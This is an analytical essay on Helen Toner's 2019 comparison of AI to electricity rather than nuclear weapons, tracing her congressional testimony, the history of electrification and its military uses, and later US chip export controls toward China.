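# Helen Toner's comparison of AI to electricity rather than nuclear weapons

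## Who Helen Toner is and what she said in 2019

Helen Toner is an Australian researcher who works on artificial intelligence and national security. In the summer of 2019, she was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, and she argued that AI is more like electricity than like nuclear weapons. Electricity is a general purpose technology, one that can significantly affect every sector of the economy and society. Nuclear weapons have very few uses, and a state either has them or doesn't. The difference mattered because many people in Washington were then describing AI as an arms race with China, and Toner expected officials who thought of AI as military hardware to write bad policy for it.

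Toner made the argument twice. On 7 June 2019 she gave written and oral testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. Both versions are in the commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). A couple of weeks later she gave a long podcast interview, which Wiblin and Harris (2019) published on 17 July as *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*. The comparison with nuclear weapons comes from the interview; in the written testimony she contrasted electricity with nuclear energy.

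### Career

Toner has a degree in chemical engineering from the University of Melbourne. Before joining CSET, she was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She also co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 authors on how people might use AI to cause harm.

She then spent most of 2018 in Beijing, studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI and taking 20 hours of Chinese lessons a week. She told Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, that after nine months there she felt "in no way qualified to call myself an expert on China". But she had noticed that people in China, at least in public, talked very little about AI arms races and much more about how to profit from AI.

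CSET opened in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy gave the center $55 million, its largest grant up to then. Wiblin told his listeners that CSET's biggest donor also supported 80,000 Hours, the careers organization behind his podcast. When Toner testified, the center was five months old and had not yet published any reports. She prepared by reading her colleagues' drafts.

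She later sat on the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and took part in removing its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. According to the EA Crux Project's *Helen Toner*, this made her one of the most prominent people in AI policy. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* dates her appointment as the center's interim executive director to 2 September 2025, and her Georgetown University biography, *Helen Toner*, gives the title without "interim".

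Toner had doubts about arms-race talk. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a later and critical history of how that talk became policy, nevertheless lists her employer, CSET, among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race with China.

### The debate in Washington

An arms race, in the literal sense, is a rivalry in which each state builds up weapons in response to the other's build-up. Use of the phrase for AI grew quickly. A Google search for "AI arms race" returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by November 2018, according to *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a review essay that Toner wrote for *Foreign Affairs* with fellow researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Jeffrey Ding.

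Senior people encouraged this talk. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, predicted in 2017 that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and dominate the industry by 2030. Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, wanted China's advances to be a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957 that would set off a national effort. Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told a congressional hearing that dominance in AI and a few other technologies would give China a chance to reset the global balance of power, according to Nextgov's *China is Using Tech to ‘Reset the Global Balance of Power’* (2018). Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that under President Trump, people invoked the Cold War almost daily to describe the rivalry between the two countries.

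The talk came with proposals to restrict research by classifying algorithms, controlling their export, or keeping foreign students and partners out of American laboratories. The commission Toner addressed was a natural audience for such ideas. Congress created it in 2000, as Toner understands it, to guard against the risks of closer ties with China, which was entering the World Trade Organization. Thea Lee, one co-chair of the hearing, opened by calling China's drive for a decisive advantage in AI and other fields "a significant threat". The other, Robin Cleveland, warned that American universities and companies could become "unwitting partners" of the Chinese military.

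Toner was not the only dissenter. Three months before she testified, Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) had argued against treating US-Chinese competition as zero-sum, on the grounds that researchers in the two countries share data, write papers together and work on similar problems. The *Foreign Affairs* essay had made a more guarded case. In it, Zwetsloot and colleagues argued that *AI Superpowers*, a book by the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee, exaggerated China's strength and so risked encouraging the arms-race thinking Lee himself warned against. They wanted the United States to fund basic research and act against illicit technology transfer, which suggests they believed there was a competition. But they feared a full return to a Cold War mindset, in which governments might field accident-prone weapons too early or spread dangerous capabilities by mistake.

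Even so, the phrase "AI arms race" remained in use. By the end of 2019, Andrew Yang had warned in a Democratic presidential debate that America might be losing the AI arms race to China (Pascal and Hwang, 2019).

### The testimony of 7 June 2019

Toner's written testimony covers research norms, immigration, data privacy, human rights in Xinjiang and technical standards. It opens with a section on what kind of technology AI is, which the rest of the testimony builds on. That section begins, "Artificial intelligence is a general purpose technology." She took the concept from economics, citing a 2005 survey by Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau.

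Toner then distinguished general purpose technologies from "dual-use" technologies, a term that defense officials use more often. A dual-use technology is a militarily useful technology that also has some civilian uses. She granted that the two categories overlap, but said that military uses are one of the main facets of a dual-use technology and generally only a small part of what people do with a general purpose one. Her examples of general purpose technologies were electricity and information technology, and her typical dual-use technologies were nuclear energy, rocketry and biotechnology.

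Judgments about which technologies belong on the list can change over time. Ding, who testified alongside Toner, mentioned that people had once promoted biotechnology as the next general purpose technology, and that its big effects had perhaps not arrived yet.

Toner stated as fact that AI is a general purpose technology, but she was more careful about whether it will change the world as much as electricity did. Electricity had given people artificial light, telecommunications, modern agriculture, and elevators, which made tall buildings possible. AI, she wrote, "holds the promise of unleashing a similar transformation". Because she classed AI as general purpose, she warned that broad restrictions on research, perhaps copied from nuclear energy or rocketry, would probably backfire. She recommended measures on immigration, standards and research funding instead.

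She had about seven minutes to speak in person, and used part of them to explain the term "AI". She told the commissioners that people often spoke of it "as if it were one thing, maybe a strategic capability of some kind". She described it as an umbrella term for many ways of getting computers to do things that seem smart, from the hand-written rules of the chess computer Deep Blue to the machine learning systems of the 2010s, which learn patterns from examples.

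During questioning, James Talent, a former senator, invited any witness who thought the country need not worry about Beijing taking its technology to say so. Toner answered, "I am concerned," and said Congress should also be concerned that China might use American technology against the United States. But she thought the usual picture of theft was wrong for AI. A Chinese researcher who learns an outstanding formula for rocket fuel in an American laboratory can take it home and use it at once, but the advantage American companies get from running the software platforms on which the whole world develops AI is much harder to take.

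Lee asked whether there would be an inflection point, a moment after which it would be too late to respond. Toner doubted it and suggested thinking of AI as the next wave of improvements in software, which had changed society and warfare enormously without a single turning point. Ding added that widespread adoption of electricity had taken perhaps 40 years.

The third witness, Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, agreed that AI was a general purpose technology but found this less reassuring. AI improves existing weapons in many small ways that outsiders find hard to measure, so each military may overestimate the other. Kania thought this uncertainty could itself drive an arms race. She too held a fellowship at CSET.

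### The 80,000 Hours interview

When Wiblin asked what she had most wanted the commissioners to remember, Toner said it was how broad the technology is. She said they would make mistakes if they thought of AI as "a widget that they need to lock safely within the US's borders". She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in a sentence and checking whether it still makes sense, a test she believed she had picked up from the law professor Ryan Calo.

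Toner was the first to mention electricity in the interview, when Wiblin asked her what people get most wrong about AI and strategy. She thought they paid too much attention to autonomous weapons. Electricity made electrically powered weapons possible early in the twentieth century, but it changed armies more through their communications, transport and supply. She expected AI to spread through armed forces in the same way.

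Wiblin raised the comparison with nuclear weapons. He observed that people very often invoke the Cold War when they talk about AI, admitted that he did it "all the time", and asked whether Toner agreed that it was a poor analogy. She called it "not a great analogy", though one that had its uses, and added that no analogy is perfect. Her reason was that nuclear weapons are discrete and countable, while AI covers many different things.

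Some of the sharper lines associated with this interview come from the show notes on the 80,000 Hours website, not from Toner. The notes include the question of whether there was an arms race in electricity in the nineteenth century, and whether one would have made any sense. They also describe talk of an AI arms race as "premature". In the conversation, Wiblin called it odd to stress an arms race in a technology that companies mostly used to recommend videos and music. Toner agreed, and explained that the machine learning systems of 2019 were brittle, easy to fool and badly suited to a battlefield. She then called "centering AI weapons as the core part of what we're talking about" premature, which is a narrower claim than the one in the show notes and depended on how good the systems were in 2019. She came closest to the electricity question when she said it is "a little strange" to ask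 who will get AI first, just as it would be strange to ask who will get electricity first. She thought it more useful to ask who would manage to put it into widespread use, and for what.

Asked how far the comparison could go, she was unsure. She repeated the caveat she had given about the nuclear comparison, that no analogy is perfect, and said of AI's likely course, "Who knows what the future holds?" Just before the interview she had been looking up books on the history of electrification to learn how homes, cities and public institutions had built the infrastructure, but she had not read them yet.

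She also said the comparison fails in one respect, because AI has a large community of researchers who advance the technology and may move abroad if they dislike a government's policy. She knew of nothing like it with electricity. Wiblin suggested another difference, that two people cannot use the same electricity while millions can use one algorithm, which might let AI spread faster. She agreed. When he asked about future systems that could reason generally and take on unfamiliar work as humans do, she said she didn't consider this in her day job, though it was interesting to read about on weekends.

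Toner also took the rivalry with China seriously. She called China's growth in wealth and military power "a real thing" with consequences for the United States, and saw AI as one part of that larger competition. Wiblin suggested that slow bureaucracies on both sides might restrain an arms race. She thought they might, a little, but pointed out that militaries have to plan for what an adversary may be building in secret, and that Americans had underestimated China's speed before. She also objected to treating China like the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union wanted to spread its ideology across the world, whereas the Chinese Communist Party, in her view, cares most about stability and control at home.

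Toner still drew on nuclear history when Wiblin asked for past successes that CSET might learn from. Her first example was RAND, the research organization whose analysts worked out the logic of nuclear deterrence early in the Cold War.

### Where the comparison came from

Others had compared AI to electricity before Toner did, and she never suggested that she had invented the comparison. Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (April 2018) noted that people often called AI "the new electricity" or likened it to the steam engine. Kai-Fu Lee, in the book that Toner helped to review, likened international competition in AI to the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs. A reading list on AI and international relations that Zwetsloot (2018) compiled that July has separate headings for general purpose, dual-use and nuclear analogies, so Toner's circle was weighing them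 against one another a year before she testified.

Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance at Oxford, had compared AI to electricity in an earlier interview with Wiblin, who recommended that episode as background to Toner's. Wiblin also brought up a recent essay by Ben Garfinkel, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, which examines how strong the case is for trying to shape the long-term future by working on AI. The comparison to electricity made Wiblin more skeptical of that case. He imagined an "electricity and security analysis group" in the late nineteenth century and wondered what it could have achieved, since everyone was going to get electricity anyway. Toner had not thought about this as much as she would have liked, but she guessed that such a group could have done some good by working out in advance what the technology would make possible, such as how armies would change once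 commanders could talk quickly and reliably to units in the field.

Other writers had made the same comparison but reached different conclusions. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) describes AI as "more like the combustion engine or electricity than a weapon" but still predicts many simultaneous arms races, because so many countries will be developing algorithms and the line between civilian and military use will blur. *Are the United States and China locking themselves into an Artificial Intelligence 'arms race?'*, published by Cambridge University Press, treats the long-term economic and security effects of general purpose technologies as the reason to speak of an arms race rather than ordinary commercial competition.

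## How electricity and nuclear weapons differ, and which AI resembles

Toner's remarks in 2019 amount to five claims, though she never set out her comparison as a formal argument. Nobody can count AI the way governments count warheads. Military uses are a small part of what people do with AI. AI is hard to keep inside one country. Using it widely matters more than having it first. And it will change armies mainly through communications, transport and supply, and less through new weapons. Some of these claims describe the technology, one depends largely on how researchers behaved in 2019, and the last is a forecast.

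### Counting AI

Questions about a nuclear arsenal have definite answers. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Toner said the obvious questions are whether a country can build a nuclear weapon and, if so, how many it has and of which types. A rival can check the answers and prepare to counter the weapons it finds. She saw no equivalent for AI, which she pictured as a gradual improvement in software that lets existing systems work better with fewer people.

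Toner thought the same problem arose even with autonomous weapons, the military use of AI that sounds easiest to count. She left open whether a land mine or an automated missile defense system qualifies as one. A land mine kills without anyone deciding to fire it, yet it contains no AI. These examples show that the category is vague, but not that the objects in it are hard to count. Governments can count land mines, and many have banned them by treaty, without settling whether a mine is autonomous.

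Elsa Kania, who had testified alongside Toner, had a similar difficulty with the question of who was winning. Later in 2019, the two appeared on *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about China. Kania said she usually responded by asking whether "who" meant companies or countries, given how closely American and Chinese researchers worked together, and whether winning meant building a machine with general intelligence or having an economy that made better use of AI. She considered "arms race" a misleading phrase for a technology with so many uses, though she was worried that both countries were developing autonomous weapons. Toner added an example of how talk of a race can reinforce itself, which she called "a little bit farcical". The Obama administration published a white paper and a research plan on AI in 2016, which helped prompt China to write its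 own plan in 2017, after which Americans began to worry that China had an AI strategy and they didn't.

A single trained model is much easier to count than the whole field of AI, because it is a file of numbers that a company or government either has or doesn't have. Toner allowed for this when Wiblin recalled that the Allies in the Second World War had estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on destroyed tanks, and had treated the method as a secret. She replied that guarding that method was like protecting one machine learning model, or one dataset for a critical system, and that stopping statistics in general from spreading would be "a much heavier lift".

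Her test of replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" depends on the same distinction. Wiblin tried it on the idea of keeping AI inside the United States and got "We have to keep the t-test for ourselves" (the t-test is a standard formula for comparing two averages). The result is absurd because "AI" there means the whole field. But the test already worked poorly for one model in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, which wrote convincing text, because people might misuse it. "OpenAI is withholding its advanced statistics" sounds just as silly, yet Toner applauded the company for starting a conversation about when researchers should not publish.

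The test fails more often with today's general models. The same model can translate a contract, explain a diagnosis, and write and run a computer program. Saying that some advanced statistics wrote and ran a program is accurate in a way, but leaves out what a policymaker would want to know. The test is still useful for checking sentences like "China must not get AI".

### Civilian and military uses

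In *General Purpose Technologies*, the survey Toner cited in her testimony, the economists Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) use three criteria for a general purpose technology: it spreads to most sectors, keeps getting better and cheaper, and makes other inventions easier. They add that most technologies meet each criterion to some extent, so general purpose technologies differ from others only in degree. This makes Toner's distinction between general purpose and dual-use technologies imprecise.

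In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe tried to sharpen the comparison by separating the range of places where people use a technology from the variety of jobs it does. Every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things. Aircraft have civilian and military uses and have improved enormously, but their engines do only a few things. Nuclear fission has a narrow set of military uses, chiefly bombs, and a country can maintain its arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry. By this standard AI is much closer to electricity, and people in Washington still describe it that way. In April 2026 Robert Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF, told members of a House committee that AI is a general purpose technology, according to ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026). He stressed its promise for productivity, saying that an extra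 percentage point of growth a year would make the US economy 22 percent larger by 2045.

A technology used almost entirely for civilian work can still affect the course of a war. Ding and Dafoe cite the Zimmermann telegram, a secret German message that British codebreakers read and that helped bring the United States into the First World War. The small military share of AI use is a good reason to expect that broad restrictions would mostly affect civilians, but it is little help in judging how much a government should fear a rival's military uses.

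### Keeping it secret

Toner doubted that any country could contain AI, for two reasons. Researchers posted almost everything they found on the internet, and they would see no reason to stop. Rockets are basically missiles, so people who work on them accept that the work must stay in the country. Toner thought AI researchers would not accept this and many would move abroad. She cited their reaction to GPT-2 as evidence. The research community was "pretty outraged" when OpenAI withheld the model, even though OpenAI had explained that this was for the public's benefit.

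When Wiblin asked whether anyone had ever kept a software advance secret for long, Toner herself offered the counterexample of offensive cyber tools, the software that governments use to break into other computers. Some states do seem to have much better tools than others. Toner said this was because the tools are useful only for attack and defense. If computer security researchers thought their work could transform healthcare or education, she said, they might be less willing to "sit in a windowless basement" for the National Security Agency.

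That account is plausible, but it changes the claim. If secrecy works wherever the people doing the work accept it, then AI was hard to contain in 2019 partly because of AI researchers' habits, and those habits have since changed a good deal. The leading American companies now keep the trained parameters of their best models private and publish much less about how they made them, mostly for commercial reasons and without a government order. Ideas still leak, and researchers still change jobs. But Toner's claim is weaker for a particular frontier model than for the field, and weaker still for the scarce chips that run such models.

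### Getting electricity first

The history of electrification, which Toner had not yet read in 2019, supports her doubts about asking who will get AI first.

Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879 and opened a power station in New York in 1882. Yet by 1900 only 3 percent of homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories. These figures come from a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David, as summarized in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the era of electrification from 1894, when electricity supplied about 1 percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, to about 1929, when adoption leveled off. By then, nearly 70 percent of American households had an electrical connection.

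Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their buildings had to change. History News Network describes how a steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, with the floors stacked around it and drive belts that all moved at the same speed. Many owners, such as those of the New England textile mills, began by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and leaving the shafts and belts in place. This saved very little energy, so the first owners to adopt electricity got little out of it. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the plant around that. Growth in output per hour fell when electricity arrived in the 1890s and began to rise only after 1915.

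Something similar seems to hold for countries. In the 1980s, American officials feared Japan would overtake the United States because it dominated industries such as consumer electronics and semiconductors, Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's later book on diffusion (the spread of a technology into use). But research that Ding and Dafoe cite found that the United States got more productivity out of computers than its industrial rivals did, partly because its universities were better at teaching the skills computers required.

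Countries still compete, because when a technology takes decades to spread, a country that spreads it faster can stay ahead for decades. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Wiblin wondered whether early electrification had helped rich countries pursue their colonial ambitions by making them richer still. Toner, whose point was about what to measure, did not dispute this.

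### Electricity in the armed forces

Toner's forecast about armies had little research behind it in 2019. Two years later, Ding and Dafoe supplied some. Although both worked at the Oxford center where Toner had been an affiliate, their work is a serious attempt to find out how electricity affected military power.

People at the time expected electric weapons. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace. In 1911 a magazine predicted waves of electricity that would destroy everything for hundreds of miles. As late as the 1930s, the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into rumors of a German death ray. He thought such a weapon unlikely and suggested using radio to detect things instead of destroying them.

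Electricity's actual uses were less dramatic and included searchlights, telegraphs, field telephones, radio and radio jamming. It also multiplied factory output. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Cheap electricity accounted for much of the increase. These changes took a long time. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers disliked taking orders from the shore.

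Toner was right that electricity's main effects would not come from electrically powered weapons, but her contrast between weapons and everything else is a little too neat. Electricity also made an old weapon much deadlier. Electric instruments let a battleship aim and fire all its big guns together at long range, which was the crucial advance in the dreadnought, the most important warship of the period.

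Ding and Dafoe also found that electricity widened the gap between strong and weak armies. Some scholars had argued that general purpose technologies narrow it, because commercial products are available to everyone. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but it had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans listened in on Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

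Russia was poorer than Britain, so it might have lagged in any technology. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which had few civilian uses, and found that Russia was much closer to Britain there, with 18 modern boats before the war, some as good as any in the world. The comparison covers only two countries and one war, and Ding and Dafoe themselves warn against generalizing from a single case. They also note that AI can act autonomously, which electricity can't. If AI follows electricity's timetable, they forecast that its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s, though they allow that technologies may now spread faster.

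Toner expected the Pentagon to use AI first in logistics, personnel and finance, because "all of DOD is basically one huge back office". She thought people were too easily drawn to the most vivid example, and not only with weapons. For example, she had told Julia Galef, host of the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, that fears of China's social credit system were somewhat overblown. She later explained to Wiblin that the system was still at the prototype stage and a fairly small part of how the Chinese state controls people. She found the wider apparatus of surveillance, censorship and camps in Xinjiang extremely concerning.

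### Where AI and electricity part company

The most obvious difference between AI and electricity is the one Wiblin raised, that software costs almost nothing to copy and so might spread faster. Oddly, he and Toner both rejected the slogan "data is the new oil" partly because many people can use the same data but only one can burn a barrel of oil, an objection that also counts against comparing AI to electricity.

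Falling prices have not always sped up adoption, however. Relative to other prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper in four decades. Yet Jovanovic and Rousseau found that households adopted the personal computer no faster than they had adopted electricity, and that businesses were slower. A likely reason is that the machine itself was a small part of the cost of adopting it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, argue that adoption of both the internet and AI depends on the benefits and on co-invention costs, which are the costs to users of working out new ways of doing things around the technology.

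ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within three years hundreds of millions of people were using it every week, whereas electricity took decades to reach most American homes. But counting chatbot users is like counting homes with a light bulb. The equivalent of a factory rebuilt around electric motors is a firm that has reorganized its work around AI, and such firms are much harder to count. One good reason to expect them to appear faster than the rebuilt factories did is that a model that writes software can do some of the reorganizing, which an electric motor could not.

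Toner may have conceded too much when she said that electricity had no research community like AI's. Between 1872 and 1882, twelve journals devoted to electricity appeared in cities from Chicago to St. Petersburg. As with AI now, governments depended on experts who could work elsewhere. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, complained in 1896 that most of the men who became good at electrical work in the Navy left for universities and private companies.

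Wiblin drew a more troubling objection from Garfinkel's essay, that early work may change little if everyone gets the technology anyway. Toner's reply relied on foreseeing what electricity would make possible, but such predictions have a poor record. Even Fiske, one of the most perceptive observers of his time, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

Preparing for electricity worked better than trying to predict its effects. In 1899 Congress merged the Navy's engineers with its other officers, which required every officer to know some engineering, and one later study found that this probably helped the Navy adopt technologies like electricity. Russia suffered from having too few trained people. But these choices affected how particular countries fared over a few decades, so they only partly answer Garfinkel's question, which was about the long-term future. Toner told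 Wiblin that she distrusted grand plans with many steps and hoped only to make government decisions slightly better.

The comparison to electricity is weakest for systems that can reason about almost anything. Toner set these aside in 2019, and said that Washington had "a healthy skepticism" about them. Wiblin had suggested thinking of each algorithm as a separate electrical appliance, which suited the systems of the time, when one model recognized faces and another recommended songs. A general model does the work of many appliances. Toner contrasted nuclear weapons, which have very few uses and which a state either has or lacks, with electricity, which has countless uses and is too spread out for anyone to possess. A general model has countless uses like electricity, but one company can have it while another lacks it, as with states and nuclear weapons.

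## What the two comparisons imply for US policy toward China

An official who pictures AI as a weapon will want to keep it inside the country. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Toner named two obvious ways to try, which are restricting immigration, either from everywhere or only from rival countries, and putting export controls on the technology. Export controls would restrict people too, because of a rule on "deemed exports". When a foreign national starts working on a controlled technology in an American laboratory, the law counts that as an export because the technology has gone, as Toner put it, "into their foreign brain".

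Toner thought such rules made sense for rockets. For AI, she expected them to backfire, first by hindering American research and then by driving the best researchers abroad. Americans would probably go to Canada or Britain, and researchers from China or Russia might go home. Those who returned to China would take with them expertise that the rules were meant to keep out of the country.

Wiblin vaguely recalled that the United States had once controlled the export of encryption that everyone overseas was already using. Toner didn't know the case but found it plausible, and Wiblin had the history roughly right. For much of the 1990s the government restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies sold weaker products abroad while foreign programmers wrote their own. This supports Toner's view that controls on software can hurt the country that imposes them, but it is little evidence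 of whether researchers would emigrate.

Toner wanted Congress to make immigration easier for people with AI skills, spend more on basic research, and support work on AI standards at NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to the interview's show notes, immigration is the main policy area that advances in AI should affect. That priority fits the comparison with electricity, since a shortage of electrical engineers hurt Russia more before 1914 than any lack of access to the technology.

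Toner also said the United States should stop envying China and put its own liberal democratic values at the center of its policy. She said it was easy to feel "kind of jealous" of how Chinese companies relate to their government, but the United States would never manage to "out-China China". This advice doesn't depend much on the comparison, because policymakers can value open institutions whatever they think AI resembles.

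Toner still accepted some restrictions, such as the existing controls on particular pieces of software with military uses. She also endorsed criteria from Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy known for recommending a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning that the government should control only a few technologies but guard them closely.

### Light bulbs and lithography machines

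The United States later restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. CSET's research had contributed to these controls, which seems to contradict what Toner, then its director of strategy, told Congress in 2019. When she returned to Wiblin's 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, he asked how she felt about that influence in hindsight.

Toner replied that controlling chips was a different policy from controlling semiconductor manufacturing equipment, the machines inside chip factories. CSET had begun in 2019 by studying what AI progress requires, including skilled people, data and computing power. Its work on computing power focused on the equipment, and she still thought the case for controlling some of it was "really solid".

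Toner's test was to ask what a buyer will do if a seller refuses. Nobody can keep a country from having light bulbs, because it will buy them from someone else, and only the seller who refused loses. But only one company, which is Dutch, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and getting a machine to Taiwan takes several jumbo jets. Chip design software, which comes mainly from American firms, is a second chokepoint, meaning an input with so few suppliers that a buyer who loses access can't replace it.

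By this test, Toner's 2019 advice and CSET's work on chipmaking equipment are consistent. AI research was like the light bulb, because anyone denied access to it in California could read it online. A lithography machine is a physical object with only one maker, and it isn't AI itself, just as a turbine factory isn't electricity.

Toner said the equipment controls were meant to slow China's efforts to build its own chip industry, so that it stayed dependent on American chips. She thought this gave the United States and its allies a significant advantage without doing much harm to China's economy or angering Beijing very much. That surprised Wiblin, who would have called the policy fairly hostile. Toner answered that Chinese leaders had assumed since at least 2015 that Washington would cut them off, and that the first Trump administration's moves against ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese technology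 companies, had confirmed it. She may be right, but outsiders have few ways to check how officials in Beijing think.

Toner was less happy with how the government had carried out the policy. Officials had granted many licenses for reasons her colleagues could not understand, and the long argument over chips had drawn attention away from the machines used to make them.

The same test applies to American sales elsewhere. In 2025 there were reports that the United Arab Emirates would get hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's next-generation chips, and companies defended such deals by saying China would make the same offer if America didn't. Wiblin objected that China couldn't make the chips. Toner agreed, and called the companies' argument "totally disconnected from the reality".

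### What the chip controls are for

Toner found controls on the chips themselves harder to judge. If the aim is to keep China dependent on American chips, refusing to sell them can defeat that aim by giving Chinese manufacturers a protected market. Supporters of chip sales made this argument in 2025, and then China itself blocked the Nvidia chips Washington was arguing about. Toner suspected that China was bargaining, in effect telling the Americans they would have to beg, and she noted that the tactic seemed to be working.

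A year later, China's reluctance looked more genuine. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing "a paucity of orders" for the H200, then the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under license. He said Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

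Toner's main complaint was that Washington kept changing its mind about what the controls were for, which she described as "almost rug pulling". Officials first cited the Chinese military and human rights abuses. But drones carry small chips, and the image and speech recognition used in surveillance doesn't need a giant data center, so restricting data center chips was an odd way to address either concern. Officials then said the purpose was to keep China from building very advanced AI, which Toner thought made the most sense. Later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defined winning as having a larger share of the chip market, so every chip sold to China counted as a success.

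Toner had two explanations. The first was political. "China bad" was among the few things people in Washington agreed on, so a policy that would hurt China could win support without anyone saying how to tell whether it had worked. The second, which follows from her 2019 argument, was that AI is a general purpose technology with many components. A government's reason for keeping a missile from a rival is obvious, but it has to state its reason for withholding a chip that can run a hospital's software as well as a weapons laboratory's.

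Toner's distinction between machines and chips partly answers Transformer's suggestion that CSET helped build the race policy, because the center's early work supported a narrower policy than the one that followed. But a study of where a rival is most vulnerable is also useful to officials who want to go further than it recommends. And keeping China dependent is a competitive aim, even if the policy isn't described as a race.

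### Controlling AI through its hardware

Toner's 2019 argument against containment was mostly about knowledge. Belfield (2024) looks at hardware in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and finds a very different picture. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that coordinate their nuclear exports, keeps a list of dual-use goods, each with between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. By this measure, AI should be easier to contain than nuclear technology.

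Training the most advanced models is also hard to hide. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Another jump of that size, which he thought possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies. He therefore proposed an international AI agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, and an agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the best chips only if the agency had certified their rules for advanced AI.

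This is a serious objection to Toner's comparison, because chips can be counted and a government doesn't need researchers' approval to withhold them. Her own argument for equipment controls relies on the same concentration of suppliers.

But the objection is about training new models, and an existing model can be copied without a lithography machine. Belfield also names developments that would weaken his proposals, including better algorithms and ways to spread training across many sites. The chips that train frontier models also have ordinary commercial uses, whereas few businesses need the specialized equipment that nuclear exporters control. Concentrated supply makes broad controls on AI hardware more feasible than Toner's 2019 remarks suggest, but it doesn't reduce the burden on civilian users.

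### Secrecy and China's lag

Protecting a few frontier models is more realistic than it was in 2019 because the leading American companies no longer publish their best work. That doesn't strengthen the case for limits on foreign researchers, whom the same companies still want to hire.

Secrecy has not kept Chinese developers far behind. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead to China. Toner estimated at the time that Chinese language models were two to three years behind. By September 2025 her estimate was six to twelve months. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were still some months behind the best publicly released American models. American companies also had stronger unreleased models, so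 the full gap was larger.

The shrinking gap makes the 2023 reassurance look weaker and is more consistent with the warning in the 2019 testimony that AI would be hard to keep in one country. The gap narrowed even though the United States had been restricting chip sales to China since October 2022. Nobody knows how much further it would have narrowed without the restrictions.

Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's best chips, and if Bessent's guess is right, China's own chipmakers are many years behind. Even a Chinese developer with a good model is therefore likely to be short of computing power.

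A country can be months behind in its best model and much further behind in the computing power it needs to use that model across its economy. If Toner was right that widespread use matters more than getting AI first, China's shortage of computing power should worry Beijing more than its lag in models. Toner described the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, which pairs AI with sectors such as manufacturing and healthcare, as a big priority. She also cited her CSET colleagues William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who had pointed out that China was pursuing general-purpose AI as well, not leaving it to the Americans as many people believed.

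### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips can rent time on them in another country. The US government had been trying to limit this for some time. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register required companies applying for a license to export advanced chips to list remote users in China and several other countries, and required an outside laboratory to test every shipment.

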